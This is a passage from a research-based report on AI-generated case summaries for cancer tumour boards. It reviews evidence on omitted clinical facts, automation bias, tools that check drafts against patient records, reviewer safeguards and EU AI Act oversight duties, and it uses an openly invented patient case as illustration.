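The evidence on quality comes from interviews with nurse clinicians, a clinical coordinator and a clinical manager. These staff found the AI summaries concise, well organised and often clearer than manual ones. They also reported occasional misinterpreted staging and missing clinical details, and rare hallucinations. The published account doesn't give counts for these errors. A tumour board that looks at the scans has a reasonable chance of correcting a wrong stage. Missing details are more of a concern, because interviews can reveal only the omissions that staff noticed, and staff were spending half as long on each case.

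An employee of Roche, which develops this kind of software, wrote the account with Northside's manager of oncology quality. Both had a stake in what they described, but they call for prospective studies at other hospitals and for research on patient outcomes.

### Simulated meetings at Oxford

The University of Oxford is taking a more cautious approach with its own system, TrustedMDT. One agent summarises the record, another works out the cancer's stage and a third drafts a treatment plan. All three run inside Microsoft Teams, which the hospital already uses for its cancer meetings. During the discussion, members can give the system new information and question the reasons for its recommendations.

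This could be useful when someone notices an omission during the meeting. If the nurse mentioned that Mrs Harlow did not want daily hospital visits, somebody could enter her wish and the system could revise its plan. But an omission could also spread from one agent to another. If the treatment agent worked from a summary without her eGFR, the board would see an incomplete summary and a cisplatin plan consistent with it. That consistency might reassure people who should be asking about her kidney function.

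The researchers planned to test the system in two phases. In the first, they would compare its output on anonymous cases with experts' decisions and physicians' preferences. In the second, clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals would use it in simulated meetings, and the researchers would assess the user experience and how well the system summarises information, supports discussion and drafts plans. According to TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents for the web, the project received approval in December 2025 for a pilot in early 2026.

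TinyFish also expects the pilot to measure whether fewer cases are postponed. Simulated meetings can't show this, because no real patient is waiting for a decision. The university says the system needs further evaluation before it can be considered safe enough for clinical practice.

Simulated meetings are well suited to studying omissions because a mistake harms nobody. Researchers could remove a decisive fact from a summary and see whether anyone asked about it, which would be hard to justify at a real meeting. The colorectal simulation in Denmark and Norway recruited four whole teams, so recruiting clinicians should be possible.

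### A German board that saw AI advice after deciding

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from a head and neck cancer board in Mainz, Germany. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small language models could improve the board's recommendations for 17 patients. The models suggested treatments rather than writing case summaries, but the results are also relevant to how a board overlooks a fact.

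For each patient, the researchers used the information that doctors had already submitted to the board, including the diagnosis and stage, scan and pathology reports, earlier treatment, other illnesses and the question for the meeting. The two models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, ran on an ordinary laptop, which kept the data inside the hospital. The researchers prompted the models to follow German guidelines first and to answer in no more than 100 words, but did not include the text of the guidelines in the prompt.

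The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed. After reaching a decision, the members saw and discussed both AI recommendations. The state medical association's ethics committee had required this order. The committee allowed the board to change a decision only if a recommendation showed that the board had overlooked or misjudged something.

#### The scan finding that the board had overlooked

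The board substantially changed one of its 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%). In that case, the output from Gemma-3-12b had included a secondary finding on a staging CT scan that nobody had yet investigated, and the board added a follow-up examination.

In ordinary practice, a doctor checks each submission for completeness and accuracy before the meeting, and a median of 11 board members took part in this study. They all missed the finding, although it was in the information that the models received. Human preparation and discussion are clearly an imperfect standard, and software can sometimes recover a fact that people have overlooked. But one case is weak evidence of how often this happens. A colleague working through a checklist might also have caught the finding, but the study did not test this.

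The Mainz result is compatible with the experiment by Fox and colleagues because the tasks were different. Fox's AI judges did little better than chance at detecting facts that no longer appeared in clinical notes. In Mainz, the model's input included the scan finding, and the model only had to identify it as needing follow-up. A model in the Mainz study would not have helped with Mrs Harlow's kidney letter if the doctor submitting her case had left it out.

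#### Useful and hazardous advice

The board members rated the recommendations anonymously, with a median of six ratings for each model per case. The percentages in the last two rows of the table refer to ratings, not patients.

| Result | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 patients | 10 of 17 patients |
| Put the same first-line treatment first | 6 of 17 patients | 7 of 17 patients |
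| Median length | 256 words | 105 words |
| Members thought it could improve the decision | 30% | 23% |
| Members thought it contained potentially hazardous information | 27% | 17% |

The board chose curative treatment for 15 of the 17 patients, so always answering "curative" would have matched its decision 88% of the time. Agreement on whether to aim for a cure, which was 94% for gemma-3-12b, is therefore less impressive than it looks. The figure for gpt-oss-20b was lower because in seven cases its output was a request for more tests, with no clear recommendation.

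The models also failed to use important facts in their input, such as earlier radiotherapy. This is a serious error in head and neck cancer, because earlier radiation limits how much more a patient can safely receive. A case summary that mentioned the radiotherapy would not have prevented the error, because the input already included it.

Gpt-oss-20b mentioned PET-CT scans in its recommendations for eight patients and required one before going further for another five. The board recommended a PET-CT for only one patient. If software requests extra tests this often, doctors will probably start to ignore the requests, and may then ignore a useful reminder too.

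Because the board had already made its decision, it could discard bad advice at little risk. Buhr and colleagues argue that deciding first reduces automation bias. They acknowledge that doctors may find it harder to change a decision they have just made, so the single change may understate how much the models could have contributed.

A hospital could use the same order for case summaries by having a clinician write one first and then compare it with an AI draft. The clinician would have to open the record, and the draft might still include an operation the clinician had forgotten. However, the hospital would lose most of the time AI drafting is supposed to save. Buhr and colleagues put the extra work in their study at only a few minutes per case, but their models worked from information that doctors had already gathered.

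### Decisions with and without AI summaries

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the decisions that live boards make with and without AI summaries. Reviewers describe a broader shortage of evidence. *Agentic AI in medicine* concludes that researchers still test AI agents for cancer treatment mostly in simulations or on past cases. *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* lists limited prospective validation among the main limitations of AI in this field.

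Researchers more often measure whether AI and a board reach the same decision. The second of those reviews found that agreement commonly ranges from 70% to 90%. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a prospective, blinded study in Hyderabad, India, which assessed 106 cases in parallel and found moderate to high agreement. In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) consider whether guideline-based software could replace the board.

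High agreement between a board and a language model is weak evidence that a summary is good. If both receive a summary that omits Mrs Harlow's kidney disease, both may recommend cisplatin, and the researchers will count this as agreement. The omission could raise the agreement rate by removing a reason for the two to differ.

| Setting | How clinicians used the AI text | What the researchers measured or planned to measure |
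|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' study | To prepare cases | Prompts, responses, trust and willingness to adopt |
| Mayo Clinic, HAO | To review summaries of past cases | Ratings, review time and overlap with reference summaries |
| Mayo Clinic, The Daily Dose | To prepare for clinic | Satisfaction and usefulness |
| Stanford | On the screen in live meetings | Performance against physicians' summaries and lists of facts, with monitoring after launch |
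| Northside | To prepare real cases | Preparation time and staff opinions |
| Oxford | In simulated meetings (planned) | Agreement with experts, preferences and user experience |
| Mainz | As treatment advice after the board had decided | Changed decisions, agreement and ratings |

These measures do not include how many decisive facts were missing when a live board made its decision, or any effect on patients' health. Only the Mainz study reported changed decisions, and its AI text was not a summary.

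A trial that compared decisions would have to be large. Buhr and colleagues calculate that 240 patients would be enough to detect an improvement in the board's recommendation with their method, which relied on members' ratings. Harm from missing facts is probably rarer. If omissions led to an unsuitable recommendation in 3% of cases with clinicians' summaries and 5% with reviewed AI drafts (both figures are invented), researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

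Stanford sees more than 3,000 tumour board patients a year, so recruitment would be feasible. Finding the unsuitable recommendations would be harder. If a clinician needed 40 to 60 minutes to read each chart, as in the evaluation of VISTA Architect, 3,000 patients would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours. A quicker method would be to count the recommendations that doctors later abandon because of an illness the board did not know about, as the second Bristol study did. This would miss any patient whose doctor never learned of the illness.

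## Tests of ways to help reviewers catch omissions

A trial that compares boards' decisions may be years away, but hospitals can already add safeguards to the review of AI drafts. Most published tests of these safeguards deal with false statements or wrong advice. Two teams at Stanford have tested software that looks for omissions, and it finds some of them. But in the only study that checked the edited summaries for the missing facts, reviewers with the software restored no more of those facts than reviewers without it.

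### Source links

NYU Langone changed its tool after attending physicians found more errors in edited AI drafts than in edited summaries written by clinicians. According to Becker's Hospital Review, every fact in an AI summary now links to the original clinical note.

Links to source records are a sensible way to help reviewers catch false statements. If a draft dated Mrs Harlow's biopsy results 12 January instead of 12 February, the reviewer could open the linked report and correct the date in seconds. But if the draft left out her kidney disease, it would contain no statement about the disease to link to her records.

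*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a San Diego test of a summarising tool in which physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. One physician noticed that a summary left out the patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. Following a link from every sentence in that summary might not have revealed the assessment.

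Nobody seems to have published how often clinicians open source links in ordinary work, although software could easily record it. NYU Langone could add this count to its planned trial. A high count would be reassuring about whether clinicians catch false statements, but it wouldn't show that they had looked for omissions. Links may not correct misplaced confidence either, since Li and colleagues found that links did not align oncologists' trust with the systems' abilities.

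A hospital could also use the links in reverse to mark in the record which notes the draft had used. The kidney clinic's letter would then appear as unused, but so would much of the rest of her record. The marks would therefore help only if the reviewer had another way to tell which unused notes mattered.

### Checking each statement against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the work of following every link. Their software has four steps:

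1. It splits the draft into short statements, which can be whole sentences or single claims such as "the patient was intubated".
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database.
3. For each statement in the draft, it retrieves the most relevant facts from the record (up to 50 in the tests), along with details such as the type and date of the note.
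4. A language model compares the statement with those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", giving a reason.

In one example, the software checked 30 claims about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. It found support for 27 and labelled two "not supported". One of those two was that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock; according to the notes, they had done so for a procedure. The remaining claim described vomiting, which the record did not mention.

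The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients, half written by clinicians and half by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, checking a 15-statement draft by hand would take over half an hour, which is a good reason to automate the check.

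| Statements from AI-written summaries | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Open Source For You reports a slightly higher best figure, 93.2%, for the version published in NEJM AI (*Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*). The dataset for that version has 13,070 statements (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*).

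Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but the comparison favours the software because it was compared with a majority verdict, while clinicians were compared with each other. Two clinicians who each make occasional mistakes will agree less often with each other than with a majority verdict. In addition, most statements in the AI summaries were true, so a checker that called everything "supported" would score fairly well. On claims that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time.

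#### What VeriFact would do with Mrs Harlow's draft

If the draft said that her cancer had spread to her liver, VeriFact would probably catch the error. "Kidney function normal" would be harder to catch because the software treats the record as true, and Chung and colleagues warn that copied and outdated errors can persist in it. The search might retrieve both the clinic note with the copied line and the letter with her eGFR of 41, or only the clinic note.

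VeriFact could give a perfect score to a draft that didn't mention the patient's kidneys. Chung and colleagues say that the system does not address omissions. A score of "100% supported" could even do harm if a hurried reviewer took it to mean that the summary was complete.

The software may also flag a fact that a reviewer restores from memory. VeriFact's labels matched clinicians' labels less often for summaries that other clinicians had written, partly because those writers knew things that were not in the available notes. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, "unsupported" and "not addressed", agreement was only about 79%. If Mrs Harlow told her oncologist something in clinic that morning and the oncologist added it to the draft, VeriFact would give it one of those labels, and a reviewer who wanted a clean score might then delete it.

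### Checking the record against the draft

In a reverse check, the software starts from the record, identifies the important facts in it, and lists any that the draft omits. Both software and people can check for specific facts more easily than they can search for unspecified omissions, but deciding which facts are important is difficult.

#### CARE

Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, works on sentences. A language model scores every sentence in the source for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. The software flags a sentence if

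importance ≥ *τ* and likelihood that it is missing ≥ *γ*.

The researchers set the two thresholds, *τ* and *γ*, so that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions would go unflagged. To do this, they used documents for which GPT-5 had already listed the omissions. CARE met the 15% target on new documents of the same kinds.

| Source | Average sentences in the source | Sentences flagged | Omissions flagged |
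|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2 (26%) | 90% |
| Consultation transcripts | 52 | 15 (29%) | 89% |
| Hospital notes | 115 | 71 (62%) | 90% |
| Notes from several sources, for discharge summaries | 359 | 236 (66%) | 91% |

With the longest sources, a reviewer would have to read two-thirds of the original to find nine-tenths of the omissions, and a tumour board patient's record may be many times longer. Part of the problem is that importance was defined too broadly. In the longest set, GPT-5 counted 61% of all source sentences as important and missing, but a summary has to leave out most of its source. A useful check for a tumour board would need a much narrower definition, such as whether a fact could change the treatment.

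Bedi and colleagues also tested the flags with clinicians. The three clinicians who did the 38 unaided reviews did another 37 with flags from an earlier version of CARE.

| Result | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Fall in the omission rate after editing | About 12 percentage points | About 12 percentage points |
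| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result, a rise to 79%, counts a flagged omission as covered even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlighting rose by ten points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The flags made no difference to how much editing reduced the omission rate, which is the result that matters most for a board.

False alarms may be one reason. Clinicians saw about 25 flags per review, of which only four or five (17.7%) matched an omission on GPT-5's list. The clinicians' own highlights matched the list even less often (15.2%), so some of the apparent false alarms may reflect disagreement about what belongs in a summary. One clinician also rewrote most of the summaries from scratch and so relied less on the flags.

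The study was small, the clinicians were co-authors, and GPT-5 scored the edited summaries. A larger study could well find a benefit. But Bedi and colleagues showed why researchers should measure the finished text as well as what appears on the reviewer's screen.

#### OmitEHR

*OmitEHR* bases its measure of importance on what clinicians included in past summaries. The researchers collected records of 5,000 hospital admissions with clinician-written summaries. A language model labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes according to whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks the sentences, a language model checks whether the top 100 appear in the AI draft, and the software lists those that don't. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most about 13 cents.

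Two clinicians reviewed CARE's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 AI summaries. They did the same for a comparison system that also used a language model to judge importance.

| Result of the clinicians' review | OmitEHR | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that at least one clinician confirmed, out of 250 | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Suggestions that both clinicians confirmed, out of 250 | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
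| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed, out of 25 | 24 | 12 |

This is the most promising result for any of the safeguards. A reviewer can read ten suggestions in a minute or two, and on average nearly three of the ten were omissions that both clinicians considered meaningful. It also adds to the evidence that AI drafts still leave out a lot, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these summaries.

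The study measured how many suggestions were right, but not how many omissions the software missed. Measuring that would have required clinicians to read whole records, which averaged about 580 sentences. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences labelled as belonging in the summary, so many of the labelled sentences never reached the second step. The loss of facts could be smaller, because several sentences may repeat the same fact. The clinicians were shown no decoy suggestions, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed a fact that was already in the summary. Nobody edited the summaries, so *d* cannot be estimated from the result.

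Whether a reverse check would catch the omission in Mrs Harlow's case depends on which notes the software reads. OmitEHR uses the notes from one hospital stay. A similar tool for tumour boards that used the same 180-day window as the drafting software would not read the kidney letter, so it would not flag the letter's contents as missing. To recover facts from excluded notes, a reverse check must read more of the record than the drafting software did.

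Her wish to avoid daily hospital visits might remain hidden even then. A model trained on past summaries learns what clinicians usually write down, and participants mentioned the patient's preferences in only about 4% of the tumour board discussions described earlier. If summaries have the same gap, the model will learn that sentences about preferences don't belong in them. A hospital could partly correct this with a rule that lists every recorded preference or refusal, whatever its score.

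### Warning the reviewer about particular cases

Other safeguards are meant to make the reviewer more careful. Physicians in Qazi's first trial followed faulty advice despite 20 hours of AI training. In 2026 the same research group tested a "nudge", a small prompt intended to change behaviour without forcing it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, whose registration required participants to have at least ten hours of training in using a language model.

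The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The researchers based these ratings on the average from three language models of different families.

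The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). Planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so such a gain would be valuable, although the true effect could be quite small. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, so comparing them does not show that the nudge removes half of the harm.

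Physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The case-specific light has an advantage over a general accuracy figure because it directs attention to the cases that need it. But it also gives physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models, so the improvement may have come as much from better advice as from greater care.

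A traffic light could help reviewers catch omissions only if the models behind it compared the draft with the patient's record. If three models rated Mrs Harlow's four-line draft without her record, they could reasonably give it a green light, because every statement in it is true and the text is coherent. The reviewer might then spend even less time looking for the kidney letter. If the models compared the draft with her whole record, the light would be a reverse check with a simpler display. A list of missing facts would be more useful than an amber light, because it would show the reviewer what to add.

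### Making a judgement before seeing the AI's

A reviewer who forms a view before reading the draft can compare the two. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order of work in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Members of the public judged invented criminal cases, so the results are only a rough guide to how oncologists would behave.

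In the first experiment, 150 people each read witness statements in three cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. For each case they also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment and half gave it afterwards. Both groups had to confirm or change the assessment when they saw it.

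| Correct answers in the case that the AI got wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People were much more accurate before they saw the wrong assessment, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw it, and the remaining nine-point difference was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When confirming or changing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three faulty cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

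Few people simply adopted the AI's error. In the first experiment's faulty case, 92 of the 150 participants gave a wrong answer when confirming or changing the AI's assessment, but 67 of those 92 chose "medium", which was between the AI's assessment and the one the evidence supported. A reviewer of a case summary could make a similar compromise. An oncologist who remembered Mrs Harlow's kidney disease and then read "kidney function normal" might write "possible mild kidney disease", which is little help in choosing between cisplatin and carboplatin.

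Judging first also had a drawback in the first experiment. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. This difference disappeared in the larger experiment. Agudo and colleagues recommend that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. The board in Mainz followed the first two steps, seeing AI advice only after reaching its own decision.

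For summaries, the reviewer could write a short list of decisive facts before opening the draft. An oncologist who had met Mrs Harlow might write "kidneys, husband, doesn't want daily visits" in less than a minute. The oncologist would still have the list after reading the draft, whereas the people in Agudo's experiments had nothing to hold them to their first answer. Writing the list would also help an oncologist who only half remembers a kidney problem to record the doubt before a draft that omits the problem could dispel it. A reviewer who has never met Mrs Harlow would have to search the record to make the list, and so would save much less time. Nobody appears to have tested such a list with AI drafts.

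### Templates with required fields

A template makes some omissions visible. If every summary must have lines for kidney function, performance status (a standard score of how active a patient is) and the patient's wishes, an empty line prompts somebody to look for the missing information.

There is little evidence from meetings that required fields reveal missing facts. The nearest examples are the Australian lung meeting's form and the structured display in the Danish and Norwegian simulation, but neither study tested whether the structure revealed missing facts. No study of a tumour board seems to have compared a required field with free text by counting the decisive facts missing from each.

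Software that fills in the template can also defeat its purpose, because a language model can usually find something plausible to enter instead of leaving a line blank. It therefore matters which details each field requires, as these invented entries for Mrs Harlow show.

| Field | Entry that hides the problem | Entry that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Normal | eGFR 41, measured 9 January 2025 |
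| Performance status | Good | Score, date and name of the person who assessed her |
| Patient's wishes | None recorded | Does not want daily hospital visits (nurse's telephone call) |

The line "kidney function normal" contains no measurement, so if a field required a number and a date, somebody would have to find the letter or order a new test. The date should be that of the measurement, not of the note that mentions it. VISTA Architect's timeline is designed to make this distinction. Kiiskinen and colleagues explain that it dates each event by when it probably happened, whereas the source record usually shows when somebody documented it. If the system worked correctly, it would date the copied line to 2021 and the eGFR to 2025.

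If the entry for the patient's wishes is "None recorded", readers may take it to mean that she has no preference, much as clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues read too much into a withheld prediction. "Nobody has asked" would be a better entry where it is true, and a nurse or doctor who has spoken to the patient is the right person to write it.

A template can list only the facts its designers expected to matter. The dementia of Mrs Harlow's husband might fit under "social circumstances", if the template had that field. Adding a field for every possibility would make the form so long that people would stop reading it, so a template is best kept to the few items that most often change treatment.

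### A named person who has read the record

A hospital could require one named person at each meeting to have read the patient's record as well as the draft. If a second colleague instead checks only the draft, both reviewers may miss the same fact, as Skitka's pairs of students did.

No study seems to have tested this rule with AI drafts. The nearest evidence from meetings is that the London breast cancer team was willing to make recommendations for patients whom nobody had met. This supports having a formal rule, but the study can't show whether one would have improved the recommendations.

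Lack of time is the main obstacle to reading charts thoroughly. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* cites an analysis of 100 million patient visits in which clinicians spent just over five minutes reviewing each chart. Kiiskinen and colleagues' evaluators needed 40 to 60 minutes to read one thoroughly. At that rate, a board that discussed 20 patients would need 13 to 20 hours of reading before every meeting.

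Under a more realistic rule, the named person would read the letters from other specialties and the nursing notes, and search for recent results relevant to the proposed treatments. Others at the meeting could then ask that person about the record. For Mrs Harlow, searching for kidney results before anyone proposed cisplatin would take perhaps a minute, and the named person would find the nurse's note while reading the nursing notes. The rule would work best for patients with several other illnesses, because their records are the most likely to contain something that changes the plan.

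### The legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers (the companies or institutions that develop AI systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

The article requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It applies this particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which reasonably describes software that drafts case summaries. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

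The article's awareness requirement is modest given the evidence. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment but had no effect on missed actions. The article does not specifically require software to search for omissions or show which records it has left out. A provider could argue that a warning and source links are enough, although the measures must also be proportionate to the risk.

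#### Whether summarising tools are covered

These duties apply only if the software is high-risk, and a summarising tool can qualify in two ways. The first is through the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes software for triaging emergency patients but does not mention case summaries for specialist meetings.

The second and more likely way for AI software to be classed as high-risk is through medical device law. It is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and also needs an assessment by an outside body. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs such an assessment. Software that only stores or transmits records is not normally a medical device.

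A drafting tool lies somewhere between these descriptions, and its classification depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states. A general tool for shortening notes may fall outside the rules. A tool sold for preparing tumour board cases is more likely to count as a medical device, because it selects the facts on which specialists will base a treatment decision, and more likely still if it also suggests treatments. Two tools that omit the same eGFR could therefore be subject to different legal requirements.

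The Digital Omnibus amendments delayed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A European hospital that introduces AI drafts before the rules apply will have to choose its own safeguards against omissions, under existing medical device law and its ordinary duty of care to patients.
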